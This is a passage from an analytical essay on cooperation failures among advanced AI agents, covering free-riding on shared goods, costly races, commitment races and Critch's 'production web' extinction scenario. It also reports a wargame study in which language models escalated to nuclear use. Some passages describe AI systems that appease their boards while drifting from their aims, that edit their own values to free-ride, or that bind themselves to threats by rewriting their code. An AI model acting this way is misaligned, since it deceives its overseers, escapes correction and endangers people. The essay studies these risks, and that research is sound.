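3. If everyone switches, there are a million galaxies of consensium, each worth 0.001 to every person. That is worth 1,000 to each of them.

If *n* people value the private good *r* times as much as the shared one, switching together to the shared good multiplies each person's value by *n*/*r*. When *r* is 1,000, switching gives each person in a group of a million 1,000 times as much value, makes no difference to a group of 1,000, and leaves a smaller group worse off.

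The multiple is so large because each person starts with only a millionth of the resources. If two people owned the million galaxies between them, each would get 500,000 from their own simulations and only 1,000 from a universe of consensium, so neither would switch. The multiple depends on the number of different private goals, so a million copies of one AI system that all had the same goal would count as one agent. If a few powerful AI systems end up controlling nearly everything, the limit for two or a few parties is probably a better guide than the thousandfold example.

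Forethought also works through a version with ten billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. Each person's utility is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*, where *x* is their spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is their spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everyone's combined spending on consensium.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Simulations of oneself | Consensium |
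|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to a person's utility, and an extra dollar of simulations adds 0.025. The two are equal at *x* = $400, so people buy basics up to that point and spend the rest on simulations. If everyone agrees to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives raises total spending on consensium by $10 billion, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. Consensium then adds more utility per dollar than simulations, and people stop buying basics at $100.

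Coordination moves $99 trillion into the shared good, but it only about doubles each person's utility. Without coordination, a person has √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 260 units of utility. With it, they have √100 + (5 × 10⁻¹²) × (99 × 10¹²) = 505, which is about 1.9 times as much. The gain is close to double because there are ten billion people, and in this version each values simulations five billion times as much as consensium. With fewer than five billion people, nobody would fund consensium at all. Forethought tentatively considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. The size of the gain depends directly on this ratio, and there is hardly any evidence about which value is right.

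### Free-riders

Each person in the million-person example would prefer to keep their own simulations while the others switch, because they would then get about 1,001 instead of 1,000. If everyone reasons this way, nobody switches and each person still gets 1.

Better contracts may not solve the problem. If an agreement takes effect only when everyone signs, a single refusal ruins it. If it needs only 90%, each person has a reason not to sign and to hope that enough others will. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves, and who decide at the same time whether to pledge $1 each. If exactly 900 sign, each signer gains the equivalent of 0.01 × 900 − 1 = $8, and each person who stayed out gains $9. In this model, the agreement takes effect only about a third of the time.

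The odds can be far worse. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.001%, success would bring each person $900 of benefit for $1, but the chance of success is also 0.001%, so the expected benefit is less than a cent. So an enormous surplus can be almost certain to go unrealised even if nobody fights. These odds assume that everyone decides once, at the same time. Forethought spent less time on arrangements with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed, and those might do better.

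Advanced technology could create new ways to free-ride. An agent that expects somebody to propose a deal could edit its own values so that it no longer cares about the shared good. The organiser then has no reason to include it in the deal, and the agent gets what it originally wanted without contributing. But if every agent does this, nobody funds the shared good. Forethought currently thinks the best solution is for a government to tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for, as countries already do.

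Another possible answer is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains huge numbers of agents that reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. An agent that keeps its money should expect the others to keep theirs, so free-riding no longer looks attractive. Forethought suggests an agent could expect more than 10³⁰ dollars of consensium for each dollar it gives. This only works for agents that accept such reasoning, and Forethought's researchers disagree about the size of the multiple.

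### When the thousandfold gain disappears

The thousandfold gain also depends on linear values. Suppose instead that the same million people value each good in proportion to the square root of its amount, and still give consensium a weight of a thousandth. If everyone spends a fraction *t* of their galaxy on consensium, each person gets √(1 − *t*) from their simulations and 0.001 × √(1,000,000*t*) = √*t* from consensium. The sum is largest, at about 1.41, when *t* is one half. Without a deal each person gets almost exactly 1, so the gain is about 41%.

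The next table changes one assumption at a time in the original example.

| Change to the example | Each person's value, compared with no deal |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 times |
| 2,000 people instead of a million | 2 times |
| 1,030 people | 1.03 times |
| 1,000 people or fewer | No gain |
| Square-root values for both goods | 1.41 times |
| Everyone spends a fixed share on shared goods, whatever they cost | No gain |

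Forethought thinks the assumption of fixed shares describes how people behave today. People who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely give a larger part of their income. One argument for linear values is that people in a very rich future would quickly satisfy every other want. Another is that agents with linear values might end up with most of the resources because they are more willing to take risks for large rewards. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are predictions about people much richer than any who have lived, and Forethought says it is massively uncertain about what people will want in the long run.

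The shape of people's values also affects what would be lost if one actor ruled everything. Clifton considered that outcome preferable at first sight because it would avoid cooperation failures. In Forethought's linear model, a single owner spends nothing on consensium. With diminishing returns to private goods, a single owner can spend more on it than a large group that fails to coordinate, because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than those of ten billion people. For many of the functions Forethought tried, a large group that coordinates spends the most.

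We should therefore expect a surplus of a few per cent when agents have already made the most valuable deals, or when they can do nearly as well alone. Two parties with linear values can double their value only if a single use of resources is almost ideal for both. A thousandfold gain requires many separate agents with small shares and linear values, a good they all want at least a little, and some way to make everyone contribute. Without a deal, such agents would forgo 999 times as much as they would lose if a war destroyed everything they had.

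### Whose gain it is

The gain is thousandfold by the agents' own values. To an outsider, the deal only changes how the same million galaxies are used. If the outsider values a galaxy of simulations at *v* and a galaxy of consensium at *c*, the deal multiplies value by *c*/*v*. This ratio might be 10, but it might also be close to 1, since the simulated people could be just as happy as the people in the shared civilisations. An outsider who cares only about whether agents get what they want would instead add up the agents' utilities. That total rises from one million to one billion, which is again a thousandfold gain.

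Agents could also agree on something bad. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and leaving large regions of space as nature reserves, which would be worth nothing if only the lives of conscious beings matter. Uniting behind one shared good may also make a group easier to threaten with something its members all dislike. Forethought doesn't expect bad agreements to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

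The good that people agree to fund may also not be the one with the widest appeal. Suppose a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as the same amount of consensium. A deal with one billion fellow citizens is then worth ten times as much to the nationalist as a deal with ten billion people worldwide, so the nationalist funds national projects.

The agents' gains could differ most from ours when the agents are AI systems with unusual goals. In one of Tomasik's examples, one agent wants to create flourishing minds and needs stars for energy, while another wants to make paperclips and needs planets for steel. If each starts with half the stars and half the planets, trading stars for planets could double what both produce. People who care about flourishing minds would gain a great deal from this trade, but only because one of the agents shares their values.

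## Failures of cooperation that are catastrophic without any fighting

In the missed deals considered so far, each agent still has whatever it would have had on its own. Some failures of cooperation are much worse. Agents who never attack or threaten each other can use up nearly everything they are competing for, or lose control of it, because each would be worse off if it alone held back.

### Spending the prize to win it

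The contest model in which two equal rivals waste half of a prize also covers larger groups. Economists call it a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, which means spending resources to get hold of existing wealth instead of creating more. Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. A rival that spends *x* wins with a probability equal to *x*^*r* divided by the sum of the same expression for all the rivals. The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending decides the outcome. At *r* = 0 spending makes no difference, at *r* = 1 a rival's chance equals its share of total spending, and at higher values a small lead counts for more. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, works out how much the rivals spend:

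1. A rival's expected gain is *V* times its chance of winning, minus *x*.
2. It gains by spending more until one extra unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. When all rivals spend *x*, an extra unit raises them by *rV*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*).
3. Setting this equal to 1 gives *x* = *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*².
4. Together the rivals spend *n* times as much, which is a share *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize.

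With *r* = 1, the share is still half for two rivals, but it is 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. If ten rivals divided a prize of 100 equally, each would get 10. When they compete for it, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, an expected gain of 1.

The formula holds only while *r* is at most *n*/(*n* − 1). Above that, each rival would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing. The limit is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. At the limit, the rivals' total spending equals the value of the prize. Beyond it, no fixed amount of spending is stable, so the rivals vary their spending at random. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) finds that two rivals then still spend the full value of the prize on average.

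Larger prizes also attract more rivals. Corchón considers agents who can either join the contest or do productive work that earns them *ρ*. With *r* = 1, each of the *n* contestants can expect a net gain of *V*/*n*², so agents keep joining until this falls to *ρ*, at *n* = √(*V*/*ρ*). If the work pays 1 and the prize is 100, ten agents compete and waste 90% of its value. If the prize is 10,000, a hundred compete and waste 99%. The wasted share therefore grows with the stakes, whereas it stayed the same when the number of rivals was fixed. This assumes enough agents are able to compete, which may not be true if only a few AI systems are powerful enough.

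People in laboratory contests tend to waste more than the model predicts. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reports median overspending of 72% across 30 experiments. In one of them, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, apparently because they liked winning. The paper also reports that people spend more when they care about doing better than others. AI systems may not like winning, but training that rewards them for beating competitors could lead them to spend more too.

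The spending is wasted only if it produces nothing else of value. Corchón writes that someone concerned with everyone's welfare would stop fights over a monopoly but might subsidise research competitions, because they lead to useful inventions. A race between AI developers probably has features of both.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who send out "seeds", probes that land at an "oasis" such as a star, build a colony there and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

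Competition at the frontier then favours speed over everything else. As an invented example, suppose one frontier colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which 10 survive to found new colonies, while another launches as soon as it has 100, of which one survives. The second colony's line doesn't multiply, but it reaches the next unclaimed stars earlier, and after enough generations only lines like it remain at the front. Hanson's result is that, on average, exactly one of the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to colonise another, so each colony grows enormously but uses all that growth to reach the next star.

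Hanson compares this wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists take only what supports rapid growth, and those who fall behind try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Huge amounts of material would therefore remain unused, and Hanson suggests that such a wave could even have passed our solar system without touching it.

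The race may not ruin everything, because more patient colonists could follow and use the large amount that the first wave ignored. Hanson regards this possibility as perhaps the most serious omission from the model. The later colonists would be slower, and the volume they could settle grows with the cube of their speed, so at 79% of the first wave's speed they would reach about half as much space.

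The result also requires many generations of colonists who differ in their values and act independently. *Space races*, a study of rapid settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations and selection may be weaker. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race can't go on forever.

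Colonisers who want to create good lives might not lose the race. They could expand as fast as everyone else and turn to other goals once they had claimed the last reachable stars. The instructions would take up very little room on a probe. If the extra weight slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. These colonisers would still have to burn a lot of resources on the way, but they could spare the last stars they reached, since nothing would be left to race for. The plan depends on whether their values survive many rounds of copying and whether they control a good part of the frontier from the start.

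An agreement on who gets which stars could avoid most of the waste, but the parties would have to make it early. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". If they fail to coordinate then, much of the accessible universe could go to waste even without any fighting.

### Companies that compete until nobody is left

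In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described several ways a world with many AI systems could end in human extinction. In one, competition pushes companies to hand more and more of their management to AI systems, because the most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are sure something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

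Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users want, thought the story left out the real cause of the catastrophe. A well-aligned company would automate, trade and grow just as fast, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want to survive. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why none of it reaches their owners. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be badly misaligned, and that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

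Christiano also argued that every story of this kind contains some other problem that people would like to cooperate to solve, so we should compare work on cooperation with direct work on that problem. Better cooperation would help with many problems, but so would wiser people or more accurate beliefs. Christiano guessed that improving cooperation has a better balance of benefits and dangers than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than improving the accuracy of people's and institutions' beliefs.

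Critch agreed with much of this but denied claiming that cooperation itself is the problem. Critch's view was closer to "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. In Critch's scenario, the AI managers start out only slightly misaligned. Regular meetings with the board keep them on course but slow the company down, so the board drops the meetings to keep up with competitors. Every board would prefer that all the companies kept the meetings, but the boards fail to agree to do so. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, since small imperfections can add up. A system that is 99.99% reliable at each of a million independent steps has almost no chance of completing them all without an error.

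Critch and Christiano still disagreed about what to call the result. Christiano saw a system that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants as a central example of misalignment. They also disagreed about where another researcher would do the most good. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on alignment for their own reasons, which would leave bargaining between companies more neglected. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, and that companies might be satisfied with systems that only appear to do a good job.

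Other participants in the discussion doubted that governments would let it happen. If AI advisers were honest enough to warn leaders that they would soon die, large states could force companies to slow down, and there are few enough of these states to bargain with each other. Others suggested that well-aligned systems could work out how to cooperate. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over technology until it caused human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

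The asymmetry claim depends on how much of the damage we attribute to failed cooperation. Suppose extinction is a loss of 60 and happens only if the systems are misaligned and the companies also fail to agree on limits. Solving either problem would prevent the whole loss. Critch can therefore attribute 60 to the missing agreement, and Christiano can attribute 60 to misalignment. Both are right, but adding the two figures would count the same loss twice. If the alignment problem would have been solved anyway, the missing agreement would cause no loss.

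### The race to superintelligence

States may face the same difficulty as Critch's companies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). The argument assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they make a race extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

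If superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even if the state building it avoided war, it could lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than any army. A race makes this more likely because it shifts effort from controlling the system to making it more capable. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over rival states, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

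Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so a little trust is enough. But this threshold depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and racing would be better whatever the other side did. People who expect superintelligence to be easy to control, and who trust their own government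 with it, will think the higher values are more realistic.

A state can also decide to build superintelligence while knowing that it might kill everyone. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as a loss of control. Building is then the safer choice for the United States. An agreement would reverse that choice if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify such an agreement, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

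Only one of their three dangers involves fighting between states. The same missed agreement could lead to a war, to a system that nobody controls, or to a permanent dictatorship. If we count the war as conflict and the other two as failed cooperation, we put losses from the same failure on both sides of the comparison.

### When a missed agreement becomes permanent

A missed deal usually does limited damage because the parties can try again. Suppose a deal would be worth 40 units a year, and the parties have a 5% chance of reaching it each year. They wait about 20 years on average and forgo about 800 units. If they can never try again and the resources at stake last a billion years, they forgo 40 billion units, or 50 million times as much.

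Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could make such permanence possible by supporting extremely stable institutions devoted to almost any set of values. Such an institution would mainly need to preserve information about its values, have AI systems that carry out its intentions faithfully, and prevent anyone from disrupting it. In the past, information became corrupted as people passed it on, and writing helped but could record only a little. Artificial general intelligence would allow people to preserve whole minds, which could later settle questions about what the founders meant. Finnveden and colleagues also consider past threats to institutions, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. AI systems don't age, and a sufficiently dominant institution would face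 no threat from foreign powers.

Suppose the major powers divide the reachable galaxies once and set up institutions like these to run each share. If they haven't agreed by then to fund a moral public good, every galaxy may go to private goals for as long as its resources last. In the example of a million owners, the owners would forgo 99.9% of what they could have had by their own values, even though they all keep their promises and nobody loses territory.

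However, locking in values doesn't necessarily lock in a division of resources. An institution with fixed goals should still accept any deal that advances them, unless something else prevents later deals. Distance could prevent them, and so could projects that have already used up the resources. An institution might also refuse all future negotiations to protect itself from extortion, and so give up the gains from trade. But the technology that locks in values could also make good agreements permanent, so lock-in raises the stakes of early bargaining without making failure more likely.

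### Which side these cases belong to

The answer depends partly on the baseline, meaning what the agents would get if they had no dealings with each other. Suppose ten rivals want an unclaimed region worth 100, and racing for it would leave them with a total of 10. If the baseline gives each of them a tenth of the region, racing causes a loss of 90. But agents who have no dealings may simply race, in which case the baseline is 10 and the 90 is a forgone gain. A war that then destroyed everything would destroy only the remaining 10, so the missed agreement would be nine times as bad as the war.

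The classification can also reverse the conclusion about the asymmetry claim. In the first example of A and B, conflict caused an average loss of 9 per negotiation and missed deals a loss of 8. Suppose another 10 of every 100 negotiations turn into races that use up the 60 the agents would have had by keeping apart, which adds an average loss of 6.

| How we count the races | Conflict | Failure to cooperate |
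|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 9 | 8 |
| As forgone gains | 9 | 14 |
| As conflict | 15 | 8 |

The claim can be defended by counting races as conflict, as the broad definition used by Hammond and colleagues does, but it then loses most of its content. If we call a failure of cooperation "conflict" only when it is very large, the claim means little more than that large failures are worse than small ones. It also stops being a reason to work on wars and threats in particular, because a treaty between AI developers or an agreement about distant stars would count as preventing conflict too.

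The narrower meaning of conflict, war or executed threats, is more useful. A race that involves neither then counts as a failure to cooperate, to the extent that an agreement would have prevented the damage. Under this definition, the asymmetry claim holds only if the losses from conflict exceed those from ordinary missed deals and these catastrophes combined, which is considerably harder to show than that a war is worse than a failed trade.

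A race can destroy everything the agents had, just as a war can, so wars are much less distinctive in this comparison. Executed threats are still distinctive because they can involve creating suffering on purpose, which nobody in a race sets out to do. A production web could cause a great deal of suffering if its machines were able to suffer, but only as a side effect.

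## How likely catastrophic conflict is compared with missed cooperation

Even a terrible war adds little to expected losses if it almost never happens. The second premise of the asymmetry claim therefore depends on the ratio *m*/*q*, where *m* is the chance that an encounter ends in a missed deal and *q* is the chance that it ends in catastrophic conflict. A high ratio counts against the claim. If conflict is defined narrowly, *m* also includes races that use up a prize without fighting.

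Nobody has measured how likely advanced AI systems are to enter catastrophic conflict or to miss chances to cooperate. But researchers have a theory of why agents fight when a better deal exists, and it suggests how both likelihoods might change as AI systems become more capable.

### Why agents fight when a better deal exists

Clifton, Sammy Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) trace costly conflict between rational agents to private information, an inability to commit, and commitments that clash. Some agents may also have preferences that make conflict attractive. They believe these causes cover all but a few implausible cases.

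Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side doesn't. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would be worth 30 to A. A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be low or high. If they are low, B will concede at most 70, and if they are high, up to 95. A can demand 70 and be sure of getting it, or demand 95 and risk a war. The higher demand is better for A if B is more than 40/65, or about 62%, likely to accept it. If A puts that chance at 70%, it will demand 95, and three such disputes in ten will end in war.

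The same gamble causes missed deals. If a refusal only meant going separate ways, leaving A with 60, A would demand 95 whenever the chance of acceptance was above 29%. If a refusal meant a war that left A with −1,000, A would demand 95 only if the chance of acceptance was above 98%. Private information should therefore cause many more missed deals than catastrophes, if agents understand what they are risking.

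Advanced AI could remove much of this uncertainty. If B's losses from fighting are low, B would like to prove it. Once every such agent offers proof, others will probably infer that an agent that stays silent has high losses, so nobody gains by staying silent. This reasoning fails if the proof would also expose a weakness. Clifton suggests that AI systems could then make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the bargain requires.

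Goldstein expects the opposite in disputes between AI systems and people. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily see how the systems reason, and neither side would have earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Two AI systems of similar design might understand each other better, but they would also lack precedents.

An inability to commit to a deal can cause a war even when both sides have complete information. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each side 20. A has a 50% chance of winning today but only a 20% chance next year. War now is worth 30 to A, but war next year would be worth nothing, so B could then take almost the whole prize. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave A 35, but B can't guarantee that it will keep the deal once it is stronger, so A attacks now. Goldstein thinks AI makes such shifts in power more likely, because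 capabilities can jump suddenly and AI systems may improve themselves. But AI systems might also be able to build a joint successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. That would solve A's problem and also make ordinary trades safe.

Greater capability doesn't remove a preference for conflict, and it makes a spiteful agent better at causing harm. A taste for risk may be easier to deal with. Tomasik's agent, which values resources at the square of their amount, would prefer an even chance of winning a war to a guaranteed half of the resources, even if the war destroyed up to 29% of them. But two such agents would do better to toss a coin for everything, since that destroys nothing, if they had a way to make the loser accept the result.

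### Whether very capable AIs would simply cooperate

These remedies suggest that sufficiently advanced AI systems might be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, named this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". Game theory gives the hypothesis some support. Suppose agents know each other's situation, can make commitments conditional on each other's commitments, and can let a shared random draw decide between outcomes. Then any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can be reached through strategies that no agent would gain by abandoning. Clifton notes that if agents can also disclose private information on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement, an efficient solution exists even when they are initially uncertain about each other.

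Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give several reasons why AI systems might still fight:

- Building a more transparent successor may take time, and an agent that stops to do it could fall dangerously far behind its rivals.
- AI systems may learn to start destructive wars before they learn to redesign themselves or inspect each other, in which case early systems might be little better than people at avoiding war.
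- Some facts may be too complicated to disclose. The only way to learn how willing a vast civilisation is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it, and it would still be hard to check that the simulations were accurate.
- Agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to, however well they can disclose information and keep promises.

Perfect credibility might end some kinds of conflict, but a small improvement in credibility could make things worse by encouraging agents to commit to more threats, some of which they would then have to carry out.

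The arguments about transparency and the order of capabilities apply mainly to the early stages of advanced AI. They still matter, since a few early agreements may determine who controls most of the resources. But they support only a temporary danger, and the premise also depends on how large that danger is. Suppose the chance of catastrophic conflict is 0.5% a year for ten years and zero afterwards, which is about 5% in total. Even if such a conflict destroyed everything, the expected loss would be about 5% of what the agents had. Permanently forgoing gains from cooperation worth more than that would be a larger loss.

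### Commitment races

The problem of committing too early doesn't obviously go away with time. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time.

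The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment, and that may not be the one that commits second. In a game of chicken, both drivers can throw out their steering wheels if neither knows what the other has done. DiGiovanni's two AIs make the same mistake when each locks in a demand for 60%, since both demands can't be met.

To avoid conflict, each AI could promise to lower its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni explains that each may prefer a commitment without this exception, because an AI known to back down when demands clash gives its rival a reason to demand more.

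Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose A's value is proportional to its share of a resource, while B's grows with the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A about 67%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%. If A insists on the first and B on the second, their demands exceed the resource by only about 5%, but each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

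A simple model helps show how often such clashes might happen. Suppose two AIs each lock in a demand for either 60 or 40 out of 100. If both choose 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If only one chooses 60, each gets what it demanded. If both choose 60, they clash and each gets *w*. Let *p* be the chance that the other AI chooses 60.

1. Demanding 60 is worth *pw* + 60(1 − *p*) on average.
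2. Demanding 40 is worth 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*).
3. These are equal when *p* = 10/(50 − *w*). If both AIs choose 60 with this probability, neither can gain by changing its plan.
4. They then clash with probability *p*².

| What a clash leaves each AI | Chance that each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Total lost in a clash | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 60 | 6.7 |
| −50 | 10% | 1% | 200 | 2.0 |
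| −200 | 4% | 0.16% | 500 | 0.8 |

Worse clashes have a smaller expected loss because their probability falls faster than their damage grows, which counts against the second premise.

However, the result depends on the AIs judging each other correctly. In the last row, an AI should demand 60 if it thinks the other is less than 4% likely to do the same. If both put that chance at 3%, both demand 60 and lose 500. The AIs also consider only their own losses. If a clash leaves each of them with 20 but devastates people outside the dispute, they still clash 11% of the time.

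Kokotajlo mostly gives a reason to expect such misjudgements. Waiting lets an agent understand its rivals better, but committing early gives it more influence over them, so agents may commit while they still know very little. Kokotajlo accepts that people today rarely carry out devastating threats, but points out that an AI system could bind itself by changing its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have less reason to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that these commitment races are a big problem and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

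The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposes a solution. It originally argued that an agent can resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the solution might stop a small overlap in demands from escalating to disaster, which would be enough for the two AIs whose demands overlap by 5 points.

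### Making clashes less costly

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage from conflict without requiring agents to agree on what is fair. In one version, the agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would but promise to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. In another, each agent's program includes a renegotiation clause. In DiGiovanni's example, one agent insists on half the say over a new system's values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to use a doomsday device. With the clause, both make the same demands as before, but when the demands clash, both propose that each side try to take over without using any doomsday device. Because the proposals match, the agents fight without the device, which is a better outcome for both.

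DiGiovanni and colleagues have shown that, under some agreements of this kind, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. If two AIs each demanded 60 out of 100, each would get at least 40, so together they would lose at most 20.

This protection could tempt agents to demand more. Suppose an agreement raises what each AI has left after a clash from −200 to 20. If each still demands 60 only 4% of the time, the expected loss falls from 0.8 to about 0.1. But if they demand 60 as often as in the first row of the table because clashes are less harmful, the expected loss rises to 6.7. An agent may therefore refuse to take part unless it can verify that its participation doesn't change the other's demands. DiGiovanni calls this property participation independence. It is unclear whether this is enough. Some researchers think an agent's demands should also be the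 same as if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

DiGiovanni expects AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not nearly certain they will, because an early system or its developers might make a crude commitment that rules them out. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal to deflect later threats.

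The incentives are also uncertain. Agents may insist on different improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt. The published results assume that agents can verify how a rival would have behaved in other circumstances and don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. General progress in AI may not fix this before the first important commitments.

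### Which failures might outlast rising capability

Most of the abilities that prevent wars also help agents reach deals. If A can inspect B's code, it can see both how hard B would fight and what B would pay for a planet. A successor that keeps a peace treaty can also keep a trade agreement. We should therefore expect *q* and *m* to fall together as AI systems become better at cooperating. If both fall tenfold, all the expected losses shrink, but *m*/*q* and the verdict on the asymmetry claim stay the same. The verdict would change only if greater capability reduced one chance faster than the other.

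Free-riding is a reason to think that missed cooperation would outlast conflict. Even agents that can sign any contract may each prefer to let the others pay for a shared good, whereas two agents in a border dispute can't leave the settlement to somebody else. If trust and transparency ended most wars but large groups still couldn't fund what they all want, *m*/*q* would rise.

But larger numbers also create more opportunities for war. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic clash, the chance of at least one would be about 39%, and a single clash might destroy what everyone else had. So even a very small chance of conflict between any two agents could matter a lot in a world of many small agents, which is also where the gains from cooperation could be greatest. A strong central authority would help with both problems,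 since it could tax free-riders and stop wars.

Clashing commitments could also persist, because greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn what it needs to know before it commits. Safe Pareto improvements that are easy to adopt would reduce the harm from these clashes, but they would do much less about free-riding, where agents fail to contribute even though their demands don't clash. Capable agents would probably miss many more deals than they would fight catastrophic wars, but it is much less clear whether missed deals would outnumber wars by a hundred to one or a million to one.

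### How current models escalate

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about how AI systems behave in conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models chose simultaneously, and the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

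At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games included a threat of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

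King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Payne's paper instead gives 95% as the share of games in which a side used tactical nuclear weapons, which is much worse than threatening to use them.

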